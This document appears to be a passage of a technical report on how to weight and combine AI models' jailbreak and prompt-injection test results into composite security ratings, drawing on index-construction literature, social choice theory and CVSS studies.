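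Rescaling changes the trade-off rate, which is how many points on the second attack type one point on the first is worth. *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) gives the general formula for a weighted average of rescaled components. The rate is the ratio of the weights multiplied by the ratio of the slopes of the two rescalings, where a slope is how far the rescaled value moves per unit of the original. Under min-max rescaling, the slope is one over the range. With equal weights, the rate is therefore 18/50 = 0.36 in the first row of the example and 58/15 = 3.9 in the second. Both publishers would say "equal weights", although their rates differ by a factor of more than ten. Since A is 10 points ahead on the first attack type and 8 behind on the second, it wins whenever the rate is above 0.8, so it loses in the first row and wins in the second.

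With log-odds the slope is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the trade-off between types also depends on the model's current rates. If a model is at 2% on the first type and 40% on the second, equal weights make a small improvement on the first worth 12 times as much as the same improvement on the second. The Human Development Index had a similar feature because it used the logarithm of income. Decancq and Lugo calculate that it made an extra year of life expectancy worth nearly $7,000 of income per person in Belgium and $300 in Ivory Coast. Few people would have defended those values if someone had proposed them openly.

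A security rating could avoid this kind of surprise by publishing its trade-offs in the original units, for example "one more successful injection per hundred attempts is as bad as four more successful jailbreaks per hundred". Readers can tell whether they disagree with that much more easily than with "20% jailbreaks, 80% injection, after standardization".

### Implicit weights from pooling attempts

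A tester who pools all attempts and reports one overall success rate has chosen weights without mentioning them. If attack type *i* has *n*ᵢ attempts out of *N* in total, and a success rate of *p*ᵢ, then

pooled rate = Σ *n*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / *N* = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × *p*ᵢ.

In a pooled rate, the weight on each attack type is its share of the attempts. With 300 attempts of the first type and 700 of the second, Model A's pooled rate is 24% and Model B's is 21.4%, so B looks safer, but with 500 of each, A does. Testers may well write more prompts for an attack type because those prompts are easy to write, which is a bad reason to give it more weight.

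Counting tests instead of attempts has the same effect. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index of 166 equally weighted indicators. Of these, 57 are environmental, so the environment has an embedded weight of 34%.

Pooling can even reverse a ranking if the mix of attempts differs between models. Suppose the two types of attack succeed 10% and 40% of the time against one model, and 15% and 45% against another. The first model is safer on both. But if its results come from 100 attempts of the first type and 900 of the second, and the other model's from 900 and 100, the pooled rates are 37% and 18%, so the safer model looks about twice as bad. A tester who drops prompts blocked by a provider's filter, as Ubicloud does, and then pools the rest could get this reversal, because different filters block different prompts.

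### Measuring a component's actual influence

Unequal spread and correlation create a different kind of implicit weight. They change how much each component contributes to the differences between models' overall ratings, but not the rate at which gains on one component offset losses on another.

Paruolo and colleagues measure this influence with the correlation ratio, a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For an overall rating *y* and a component *x*ᵢ, it is

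*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*y* | *x*ᵢ]) / Var(*y*).

To estimate the numerator, we plot every model's overall rating against its result on the component, draw a smooth curve through the points, and take the variance of the curve's height across the models. We then divide by the variance of the ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the component alone determines the rating, and a ratio of 0 means that the average rating is the same whatever the component's value. In general, the ratio is the fraction of the variance in ratings that would disappear, on average, if we could hold the component fixed.

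If the curve is a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation between the component and the rating. If the components are also uncorrelated with each other, it becomes

*S*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ²σᵢ² / Σ *w*ⱼ²σⱼ²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of component *i*. Influence grows with the square of both the weight and the spread. Suppose jailbreak success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and injection rates have one of 5 points. With equal weights, jailbreaks have 400/425 of the influence, or 94%.

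Correlation has a similar effect even when the spreads are equal. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. Publications are unrelated to the other two, which have a correlation ρ with each other. The variance of the rating is (3 + 2ρ)/9, and the correlation ratios are

publications: 1/(3 + 2ρ); teaching and administration: (1 + ρ)²/(3 + 2ρ) each.

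With ρ at 0.7, these come to 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others, so teaching has nearly three times the influence of research. (The ratios add up to more than 1 because teaching and administration share much of their influence.)

Near-duplicate tests, like the second jailbreak test in the report's first example, are the limiting case. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task reverses their order.

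Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, split a component's influence into a correlated part, which comes from its correlation with other components, and an uncorrelated part, which it has by itself. They predict the component from all the others, then fit a curve of the overall rating against the residual, which is what the prediction misses. The variance of this curve, again divided by the variance of the ratings, is the uncorrelated part. Subtracting it from the correlation ratio leaves the correlated part. If nearly all of a component's influence is correlated, changing its weight may hardly affect the result. A negative correlated part suggests that models that do well on this component tend to do badly on others. A single score then hides the tradeoff, and it may be better to publish the components separately.

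Paruolo and colleagues found that in most of the real indices they examined, no set of positive weights could give each component the influence its label suggests. For a security rating, I think the more basic objection to adjusting weights to achieve this is that it sets the trade-offs between components for the wrong reason.

Equalizing influence in the jailbreak and injection example would take weights of 20 for jailbreaks and 80 for injections. That would mean rating one successful injection per hundred attempts as bad as four successful jailbreaks per hundred, only because the models differ less on injections. If every available model is about equally exposed to injection, injection results should have little influence on the choice between them.

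The correlation ratio is more useful as a check on how people read a rating. A publisher who gives injection 50% of the weight and finds that it has 6% of the influence should tell readers that the ranking is mostly about jailbreaks. Even this check needs a reasonable number of models. FAR.AI's leaderboard would supply only four points, and a curve through so few is almost uninformative. The result can also change when new models are added.

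### When a weighted average is exactly right

There is one case in which the correct weights follow from arithmetic. Suppose a company wants to minimize the expected harm from attacks over the next year. It expects *N*ᵢ attempts of attack type *i*, each succeeding with probability *p*ᵢ, and each success does damage *D*ᵢ on average. The expected number of successes is *N*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, so the total expected harm is

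*H* = *N*₁*D*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*D*₂*p*₂ + …

This is a linear score in the raw success rates, and the weight on each attack type is the number of attempts times the damage per success. Dividing every weight by their sum makes them add up to 100% without changing the ranking. Converting the rates to min-max or z-scores would generally make the score wrong, because it would change the relative weights on the raw rates.

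For example, a company might expect 10,000 attempts of the first type, with successes costing $50 each, and 500 of the second, with successes costing $2,000 each. The weights are then $500,000 and $1,000,000, or one third and two thirds, so the second type gets twice the weight even though it is 20 times rarer. Expected harm is $350,000 with Model A and $320,000 with Model B, so the company should choose B.

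Correlation between the success rates doesn't matter here, because expected values add whether or not the components are correlated. This helps identify double counting. Two tests should share one weight if they measure resistance to the same real attacks, but each should get full weight if they measure separate streams of attacks that each do their own damage, however closely the results agree.

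The formula needs a success rate per attempt, for attacks like those the company will face. A success rate per goal, where each goal gets many tries, can't simply be multiplied by the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates choices about attempts and aggregation from the accuracy of the judge. An error in either would cause an error in *H*. The paper also cautions that the work it reviews on judging responses doesn't establish that an automated score measures actual harm, so the damage figure has to come from another source, such as the cost of past incidents.

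The damage per success also has to be the same for every model. Let *d* be the damage an attack would do if it worked, and let *s* be 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The expected harm per attempt is

E[*ds*] = *p* × E[*d*] + Cov(*d*, *s*).

The first term is the success rate times a fixed weight. The covariance is zero only if the attacks that succeed are, on average, as damaging as the ones that fail. Otherwise, two models with the same success rate can do different amounts of harm, yet any single weight for jailbreaks will give them the same jailbreak score. Splitting jailbreaks into severity classes, each with its own weight, mostly fixes this.

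The number and mix of attempts must not depend on which model the company picks. This is probably the least realistic condition, since attackers can switch to whatever works best against that model. If they do, the weights change with the success rates, so the score is no longer linear in those rates.

Damage must also add up. It doesn't if the attacker stops after one success, if a second leak of the same password does no extra harm, or if two attacks do more harm together than separately. The OECD's general condition for an additive index is that the tradeoff between any two components can't depend on the levels of the others. Its example of a failure is acid pollution, where several pollutants together stunt plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects.

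Finally, the company has to care only about expected harm. A 1% chance of losing $100 million and a certain loss of $1 million have the same expected cost, but a small company would survive losing $1 million and not $100 million.

Where these conditions roughly hold, the company doesn't need precise figures for attempts and damage. Model A does less expected harm than Model B only if the ratio of *N*₁*D*₁ to *N*₂*D*₂ is above 0.8, the same 0.8 as before. In the example the ratio is 0.5. If the company is confident that the ratio is between 0.2 and 0.7, it can choose B and stop estimating. If it knows only that the ratio is between 0.1 and 10, it can't determine from the success rates alone which model is safer.

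## Theory: whether strength against one attack may offset weakness against another

The expected-harm formula is a weighted average, so a low success rate for one type of attack can always offset a high one for another, in a fixed proportion. This is reasonable if attackers keep to their usual methods, but harder to justify if they can switch to whatever works best against a particular model. Other formulas limit or prevent this offsetting.

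### Degrees of compensability

The review *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts formulas into three classes by compensability, or how far they let good results make up for bad ones. A weighted average is fully compensatory, because a one-point loss on one component can always be offset by the same gain on another. In a partially compensatory formula, the gain needed to offset each further one-point loss grows as the weak component gets weaker. In a non-compensatory formula, the weakest component sets a limit on the score that gains elsewhere cannot raise.

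The OECD compares two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of the product of the scores, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

### The generalised mean

One formula covers all three classes. Let *q*ᵢ be a model's resistance rate on attack type *i*, which is 1 − *p*ᵢ, and let the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The weighted generalised mean is

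*M* = (Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ^*r*)^(1/*r*).

The exponent *r* sets how much strength against one attack can offset weakness against another. At *r* = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted average, and at *r* = −1 it is the harmonic mean.

The formula for *M* is undefined at *r* = 0, but *M* has a limit as *r* approaches 0. When *r* is tiny, *q*^*r* is about 1 + *r* ln *q*, so ln *M* approaches Σ *w*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ. *M* therefore approaches the product of the *q*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ, which is the weighted geometric mean.

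As *r* falls towards minus infinity, *M* approaches the lowest resistance rate. If every rate is divided by the lowest one, the ratios above 1 approach 0 when raised to the power *r*, so only the lowest rate affects the result. Its weight becomes irrelevant too, because *w*^(1/*r*) approaches 1. A publisher who uses the minimum therefore does not have to choose weights, but still has to decide which attack types to include.

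For any *r*, the number of points on type 2 that offset a one-point loss on type 1 is approximately

(*w*₁/*w*₂) × (*q*₂/*q*₁)^(1 − *r*).

At *r* = 1 this is just the ratio of the weights. Below 1, it grows as *q*₁ shrinks.

This example uses two new hypothetical models to show how the exponent can affect scores. Model A resists 99% of attacks of the first type and 60% of the second. Model B resists 80% and 78%, respectively. The scores below weight both attack types equally, and a higher score means a safer model.

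| Rule | *r* | A | B | Weight on the first type above which A leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 55% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 74.7 | 79.0 | 62% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 60 | 78 | None |

The order changes at an exponent of about 0.79, so A's half-point lead disappears after only a slight departure from full compensation. The last column shows that changing the exponent has much the same effect as changing the weights. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean still leaves A in front if the weight on the first type also rises from 50% to 56%.

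The geometric mean only mildly limits how far strength against one attack can offset weakness against another. For Model A, a point gained on the attack type it resists less well is worth 99/60 = 1.65 points on the type it resists better. Raising that to ten points would require a power mean with an exponent of about −3.6. Resistance rates are often fairly high, and among high rates the geometric mean behaves much like the arithmetic mean. It penalizes weakness severely only when a rate is near zero, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

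The geometric mean works badly with min-max rescaling because a zero on any component makes the whole mean zero, and the rescaling gives the worst model on each component a zero. If a publisher rescaled A and B against each other, A would get 1 and 0, B would get 0 and 1, and both would have a geometric mean of zero. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise publishers who want a veto to set one openly rather than let the rescaling create it.

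A simple way to measure how much a formula penalises imbalance is to score a balanced and a lopsided profile with the same arithmetic mean. If one model scores 80% and 80% and another scores 100% and 60%, the lopsided model keeps 97% of the balanced model's score under the geometric mean, 94% under the harmonic mean and 75% under the minimum. A publisher could print this percentage next to the formula, since readers would learn more from it than from the formula's name.

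The formula may not matter much if most models have balanced results. On a made-up dataset of ten countries, da Silva Vieira and colleagues found that replacing the arithmetic mean with the minimum moved no country by more than two places. Across the other methods, changing the weights mattered about as much as changing the formula. The two countries most affected had deliberately lopsided profiles, so the effect on real models depends on how many have lopsided results like Model A's.

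### Counting successes or failures

A publisher can also apply the geometric mean to attack success rates, where lower is safer. Model A's rates are 1% and 40%, and Model B's are 20% and 22%. The geometric means are √(1 × 40) = 6.3% for A and √(20 × 22) = 21.0% for B. Model A now looks more than three times as safe, although B ranked ahead on the geometric mean of resistance, calculated from the same test results.

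This happens because a generalised mean with an exponent below 1 falls below the arithmetic mean, towards the lowest value, whenever the components differ. The lowest resistance rate is a model's worst result, but the lowest attack success rate is its best, so the formula worsens a lopsided model's rating when applied to resistance rates and improves it when applied to attack success rates.

Only the arithmetic mean avoids this. The average resistance rate is exactly one minus the average success rate, Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, so the order can't change. For every other exponent, the two calculations differ from the arithmetic mean in opposite directions.

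The reversal is most extreme when one of the rates is zero. A model that resists no attacks of one type has a geometric mean resistance of zero, the worst possible score, but a model that blocks every attack of one type has a geometric mean attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, even if every other attack works. Claude Opus 5, which had no successful attacks against it in 129 browser scenarios, would get a perfect geometric mean attack success rate however it did on jailbreaks.

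A publisher who uses attack success rates can still penalise weakness by choosing an exponent above 1, which moves the score towards the highest rate. With an exponent of 2, A scores 28.3 and B scores 21.0, so B rates as safer. As the exponent goes to infinity, the score approaches the highest success rate, which ranks models the same way as the lowest resistance rate.

The geometric mean of success rates is defensible if every halving of a rate counts as an equal improvement. But with equal weights, a fall from 2% to 1% on one attack type offsets a rise from 20% to 40% on another. Few security teams would accept that exchange, especially if the attacker can choose which type to use.

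### The weakest-link argument

The usual argument for using the minimum score is that attackers go for the weakest point, so strength anywhere else is wasted. Liebig's law in biology is similar: the nutrient in shortest supply limits a crop's growth, however plentiful the others are. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues cite this law in support of limiting compensation.

Whether this applies to a language model depends on what the attacker knows and can do. Suppose an attacker has one goal that either type of attack could achieve. If the attacker picks a type at random and tries once, the probability of failure is the arithmetic mean of the two resistance rates, 79.5% for Model A and 79.0% for Model B.

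Another attacker tries each type once and needs only one success. If the results are independent, this attacker fails with probability *q*₁*q*₂, or 59.4% against A and 62.4% against B. That product is the square of the geometric mean, so it always puts models in the same order as the geometric mean does. (If the attacker makes more tries of one type than of the other, the numbers of tries act as the weights.)

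A third attacker knows which attack type works best against each model and uses only that type. This attacker fails 60% of the time against A and 78% of the time against B, which are the models' minimum scores across attack types. With two independent tries, the chance that both fail is 36% for A and 61% for B.

Each of these means corresponds to a different attacker, and the minimum corresponds to the best informed one. That attacker seems the right one to plan for when attackers can test a model privately or read about what worked for others. Model B is then clearly safer, because A's 99% on the first attack type does not offset its weakness elsewhere.

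One reply is that attackers differ in skill and access. Someone who can only plant text on a web page can't hold a long conversation with the model, and someone chatting with it may be unable to plant anything in another user's email. Suppose a fraction *s* of attackers can use both types of attack and pick the more effective one, while the rest are split evenly between those who can use only the first type and those who can use only the second. The average attack success rate is then 20.5 + 19.5*s* percent for A and 21 + *s* percent for B, so B is safer once *s* exceeds about 3%. This threshold is low mainly because the two arithmetic means were almost tied. If A had started five points ahead, the threshold would have been much higher.

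A second reply concerns harm. The weakest-link argument works only if the attacker would accept any of the routes. Someone who wants help making a pathogen gains nothing from a model's weak safeguards against malware. For that person, the weakest link is the easiest way to get help with pathogens. The argument therefore supports taking the worst result among different routes to the same harm, but it gives no reason to take the worst result across different harms. Those do their damage separately, so their expected costs should be added. A company could combine the two steps as

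*H* = Σ *N*ₕ*D*ₕ × (highest *p*ᵢ among the attack types that lead to harm *h*),

where *N*ₕ is the expected number of attempts to cause harm *h* and *D*ₕ is the damage per success.

This is close to the reverse of da Silva Vieira and colleagues' advice for wellbeing indices, which is to average within a group of close substitutes and limit compensation between groups. Close substitutes are good for a country because it can manage with one when it lacks another, but in security the attacker has the substitutes.

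Attacks that lead to the same kind of harm may still differ in how much damage each success does. Suppose a success of the first type does ten units of damage and a success of the second type does one. An attacker seeking maximum damage can expect 0.4 units per attempt against Model A, using the second type, and 2 units against Model B, using the first. By expected damage, Model A is five times safer, but the minimum of the raw resistance rates would still favour B. A publisher who adopts the weakest-link argument therefore needs to compare expected damage, which means the minimum still involves value judgments.

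The minimum also discards information. A model that resists 60% of attacks of each type gets the same score as one that resists 60% of one type and 99% of the other, although nobody would prefer the first. Breaking ties by the second-worst result would fix this case, but exact ties are rare.

Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose a model's true resistance rate is 90% for each of ten attack types, and a tester makes 100 independent attempts of each type. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of the ten will usually land within 2 points of 90%, but the lowest will be around 85% on average. With only two attack types, the lowest would be around 88%. Models tested against more types would look weaker simply because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. The lowest rate may also just reflect the testers having better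 attacks of that type.

One compromise is to publish both a non-compensatory score and a fully compensatory one. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero (2021), in *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach*, give each country an interval between the two. In the simplest version, which runs from the minimum to the average, Model A would get 60 to 79.5 and Model B would get 78 to 79. They suggest ranking by the upper end and treating a wide interval as a sign of imbalance. A would then rank first by half a point, but its interval would be about twenty times as wide as B's, so many buyers would sensibly ignore the rank.

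A publisher could also set a floor, averaging the results but giving the lowest grade to any model that resists less than, say, 70% of attacks of any one type. Model A would fail and Model B would pass. In country rankings, Da Silva Vieira and colleagues think a country that misses such a threshold should stay in the ranking with the lowest score, because removing it could tempt some countries to fail on purpose. The drawback is that a model at 69.9% gets a much worse result than one at 70.1%, even though testing can't reliably detect that difference.

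### Letting the attack types vote

Some rules use only which model did better against each attack type, not by how much. They treat each attack type as a voter that ranks the models, so researchers can draw on two centuries of work on elections.

The main case for non-compensatory rules comes from Munda and Nardo's *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (2005). Because the weights in a weighted average are trade-off rates, Munda and Nardo conclude that anyone who wants weights to express importance must use a non-compensatory rule that compares countries in pairs. If AI models were compared this way, the model that did better on an attack type would receive that type's whole weight, and tied models would each receive half. The model with more than half of the total weight would win the pair. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that such rules may lose information about how large the differences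 are.

Their reasoning is sound, but designers of a security rating can instead stop treating weights as measures of importance and ask people directly what trade-offs they would accept. That seems better because buyers mostly need to know how large the differences in attack success are.

The rules also give different results. In an example adapted from the OECD, with models in place of countries, 21 tests each rank four models from safest to least safe.

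| | 3 tests | 5 tests | 7 tests | 6 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | K | K | L | M |
| Second | L | M | N | L |
| Third | M | L | M | N |
| Last | N | N | K | K |

Model K comes first most often, on eight tests, so it wins if only first places count. But it comes last on the other 13. Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed awarding points by position. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, L wins with 44, ahead of M with 38, K with 24 and N with 20. The Marquis de Condorcet, another French mathematician of the period, preferred comparing options two at a time and deciding each pair by majority. M wins under this rule because it beats K by 13 tests to 8, N by 14 to 7 and L by 11 to 10.

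Borda's points still allow compensation, since a high place on one test makes up for a low place on another. Pairwise majorities don't, but they can form a cycle. In one of Condorcet's examples, with 60 voters, the first candidate beats the second by 33 to 27, the second beats the third by 42 to 18, and the third beats the first by 35 to 25. Later theorists resolved most such cycles by choosing the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. Here that ranking puts the second candidate first, the third next and the first last, and it agrees with 104 of the 180 comparisons. This method can't pick a single ranking when several tie, as three do if three tests rank three models in the orders KLM, LMK and MKL.

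The main problem with using pairwise voting for security is that it doesn't protect against a disastrous weakness. A model that resists 91% of attacks of two types but only 10% of a third beats one that resists 90% of each type, by two votes to one. The rule is non-compensatory in the sense that it ignores the size of differences, which is almost the opposite of what the weakest-link argument calls for. In the ten-country dataset, da Silva Vieira and colleagues found that pairwise voting ranked one of the lopsided countries sixth, although that country had the worst score on both environmental indicators. Most formulas that use the actual values ranked it ninth or tenth.

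With only two attack types, voting means choosing the type with more weight and ignoring the other. For this reason, the OECD advises against giving any component more than half of the total weight.

Outranking methods restore some information about the size of differences between models. In the ELECTRE family, one model outranks another if the attack types on which it is at least as good carry enough weight and, in versions with a veto, it is not worse by more than a set amount on any type. With a veto at 15 points, neither Model A nor Model B can outrank the other, because A is 18 points behind on one type and B is 19 behind on the other. That is a reasonable conclusion about two such different models, but it doesn't tell a buyer which to choose. PROMETHEE, another outranking method, has no veto. It turns each difference into a degree of preference, so it can treat a one-point lead as negligible.

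Voting ranks models in the same order whether the publisher counts successes or failures. It also needs no rescaling, so it can combine results in dollars, percentages and grades. It might suit a collection like Gray Swan's, where the benchmarks use different units and there is no agreed way to convert them.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule of this kind can have every property people would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes the original question as which procedures can turn people's preferences into a single collective order. With attack types in place of people and models in place of policies, the theorem applies to any rule that uses only each attack type's ranking of the models. If there are at least three models and at least two attack types, no such rule can satisfy all of these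 conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every attack type ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the attack types rank those two.
- No single attack type always decides the result.

Each voting rule above fails at least one condition. Borda's rule fails the third condition, which is why removing the last-placed country in the previous section reversed the order of the other three. Pairwise majorities fail the first because they can produce cycles, and giving one attack type more than half the weight fails the last.

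The theorem shows that no perfect aggregation rule exists among rules that use only ranks. The OECD takes it to mean that no perfect rule can exist at all, but the theorem doesn't cover a weighted average of raw attack success rates, because that average uses the size of each difference. With positive weights on at least two attack types, it meets all four conditions: it always gives a ranking (possibly with ties), it respects unanimity, the order of two models depends only on their own results, and a big enough lead on one type can outweigh a small lead on any other.

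Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that rankings alone don't carry enough information for social decisions.

The numbers for different attack types also have to be comparable. If nobody can say how a point on one type compares with a point on another, anyone can stretch either scale without changing its meaning, and the impossibility result applies again. Min-max rescaling has this weakness, which is why Model C could reverse the order of two other models in the previous section.

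Arrow's theorem therefore shows that a publisher can't get a sensible aggregate rating from rankings alone without giving up something valuable, but it doesn't rule out sensible aggregate ratings altogether.

### When every rule agrees

These choices don't change which of two models ranks higher if one dominates the other. Suppose Model X's resistance rate is at least as high as Model Y's for every attack type, and higher for at least one. Model X then scores higher under every increasing rule, meaning any rule whose score always rises when one resistance rate rises and no other falls.

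To prove this, we replace Y's resistance rates with X's, one attack type at a time. No replacement lowers a rate, so the score never falls. At least one replacement raises a rate, so the score rises at that step. X's score is therefore higher than Y's.

The proof holds for any formula, exponent or weights, as long as the weights are positive. It also holds if the results are rescaled, provided the rescaling is the same for both models and preserves the order of results. The minimum isn't strictly increasing, because raising a rate that isn't the lowest leaves the score unchanged, so X can tie with Y but can't score lower. The same is true of a geometric mean when one of the rates is zero.

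The converse is also true, because if Y is better than X on even one attack type, a weighted average that puts nearly all its weight on that type will rank Y higher. Dominance therefore covers exactly the comparisons on which all increasing rules agree.

Dominance gets rarer as testers add attack types. If the order of two models on each type were an independent coin flip, one would dominate the other half the time with two types, one time in 16 with five, and one time in 512 with ten. Real results are probably correlated across attack types, which makes dominance more common than that. But unless two models are tied on every type so far, adding a type can end dominance but not create it, and a tenth of a point of noise on the new test may be enough to end it.

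A weaker condition is often more useful. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison robust if it comes out the same way for every set of weights in a chosen range. This is easy to check for a weighted average, because the gap between two models' scores changes linearly with the weights, so it is enough to check the extremes of the range. Under the arithmetic mean, Model A leads Model B by 0.5 to 7.9 points when the first attack type gets 50% to 70% of the weight, so its lead is robust over that range. For its lead to be robust, the range would have to start above 55% under the geometric mean and above 62% under the harmonic mean.

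## Asking experts and users for the weights

Checking that a model's lead holds for every weight between 50% and 70% is only useful if there is a reason for choosing that range. A publisher can look for a reason by asking experts or users what weights they would choose. Their answers depend a lot on how the question is worded, and the same person may answer differently when asked again.

### Three ways to ask

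In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the average allocation becomes the weights. The OECD calls this method transparent and quick, but warns that experts tend to become inconsistent with more than about ten components. It also recommends choosing experts on the whole subject rather than on single components. A panel of prompt-injection researchers, for example, would probably give prompt injection a high weight.

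Experts may also give a type of attack more points because it seems urgent. Someone who thinks developers have neglected indirect injection might give it extra points for that reason, but this would count the neglect twice, since poor results against injection already lower a model's score.

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), an expert compares two components at a time and says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (nine times as important). Suppose an expert considers indirect injection twice as important as single-turn jailbreaks and three times as important as multi-turn jailbreaks, and considers single-turn jailbreaks twice as important as multi-turn ones. Each cell below shows how important the attack type in its row is relative to the one in its column.

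| | Injection | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 54% |
| Single-turn | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Multi-turn | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.55 | 16% |

AHP takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. With three components, this gives the same result as dividing each row's geometric mean by the sum of the means, so injection's weight is 1.82/3.37, or 54%.

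The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent, because two doublings should make injection four times as important as multi-turn jailbreaks, not three. AHP measures this with an inconsistency ratio, which here is below 0.01, well under the usual limit of 0.1. Another expert might give circular answers, rating the first type five times as important as the second, the second twice as important as the third, and the third twice as important as the first. AHP would still produce weights (44%, 24% and 32%), but the ratio would be around 0.9. A low ratio shows only that one expert's answers are consistent with each other, and other experts may still disagree.

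In budget allocation and AHP, respondents judge importance, but a weighted average needs trade-off rates. In conjoint analysis, which is popular in market research, respondents choose between complete options, and the analyst works out which trade-offs would explain their choices. In the report's first example, Model A resisted 98% of jailbreaks and 70% of injections, and Model B resisted 90% and 84%. A buyer who judges by a weighted average and picks A over B must put more than about 64% of the weight on jailbreaks. Suppose the same buyer then picks a third model, which resists 90% of both, over A. A leads that model by 8 points on jailbreaks and trails it by 20 on injections, so the weight on jailbreaks must be below 20/28, or about 71%. Together, the two choices place the weight between about 64% and 71%.

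Real choices are less tidy, so conjoint analysis needs many respondents, and the analyst has to assume a formula. If the buyer rejects any model that resists less than 75% of attacks of any one type, no weighted average will describe the buyer's choices properly. Even so, conjoint analysis seems the best of the three methods for a security rating, because it asks people to make the decision the rating is supposed to help with.

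The weights can differ substantially between methods. In the OECD's example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, the university indicator gets 12.5% of the weight under equal weighting, 18% under budget allocation and 25% under AHP. Across the three methods, in that order, South Korea rises from fifth to fourth to second and the Netherlands falls from sixth to eighth to eleventh, while Finland stays first. Some of the difference may be due to who answered rather than to the method used.

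### Letting readers set the weights

The OECD lets users set the weights in its Better Life Index, which compares well-being across countries. Every dimension starts with a weight of 5, the midpoint of the scale.

In *What matters the most to people?*, Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018) studied the weights that nearly 130,000 users gave to 11 dimensions. Priorities varied by region. Education, jobs and civic engagement were particularly important to users in South America, and personal safety and work-life balance to users in Asia-Pacific. They also report that, among the users who completed a longer questionnaire, those who gave more weight to health, housing, jobs and several other dimensions tended to be more satisfied with them in their own lives.

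People may work harder at what they value, or they may come to value what they already have. If the second explanation is right, a company that sets its own weights on a security leaderboard may give more weight to the attack types its current model resists well.

People who visit a website to adjust an index aren't a random sample of the public. In *What matters most to people around the world?*, Resce and Maynard (2018) noted that representative data on people's priorities was lacking and tried to infer those priorities from Twitter, whose users aren't a random sample either.

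Letting readers set the weights would suit a company that knows how it will use a model. But someone who has never heard of indirect injection has no basis for choosing its weight and will probably leave it at the default. A security leaderboard could offer starting weights for common uses, such as a public chatbot or an email assistant.

### What happened with software vulnerabilities

Software security has much more experience turning expert judgments into numbers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that an evaluator using version 3.1 answers eight multiple-choice questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether a user has to do something for the attack to work, and how badly an attack would affect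 confidentiality. Each answer has a fixed numerical value, and a formula combines these into a Base Score. A score from 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or above is Critical.

The evaluator doesn't choose any weights, because they are built into the values and the formula. But changing one answer can still change a flaw's severity band. For example, a flaw might be easy for anyone to exploit over a network, slightly damage confidentiality and integrity, and affect systems beyond the vulnerable one. Under the version 3.1 formula, it scores 6.1 (Medium) if the attack needs a user to do something and 7.2 (High) if it doesn't.

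Evaluators disagree about whether stored cross-site scripting requires user interaction. In this attack, the attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs whenever somebody visits. The official examples count the visit as user interaction, but an evaluator could easily think otherwise, since the attacker doesn't have to trick anybody into doing anything unusual.

Wunder and colleagues tested how consistently CVSS users rate flaws. They gave 196 users written descriptions of four real flaws each, drawn from a set of eight. About 70% said attacks on a flaw in Google Chrome came over the network, and 30% said they were local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, 40% said network and 60% said local. Agreement was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw and 0.21 for the Acrobat flaw, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

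Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. But if changing one rating out of four was enough to count, and the changes were independent, each rating had only about a 25% chance of changing.

The researchers also chose flaws and questions that experts had found troublesome, so disagreement about ordinary flaws is probably lower. Participants rated alone, but reported that around ten people usually take part in an evaluation at work. However, an earlier study by Holm and Afridi found that 38% of evaluations differed in severity from the official US database, using mostly randomly selected flaws and an older version of CVSS.

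The evaluators' experience and knowledge of the documentation mattered less than the questions themselves. One especially troublesome question, Scope, was whether a flaw affects components under a different security authority from the vulnerable one. Even the system's designers disagreed about how to answer it. Version 4.0 replaces Scope with separate ratings of the impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems, which seems sensible.

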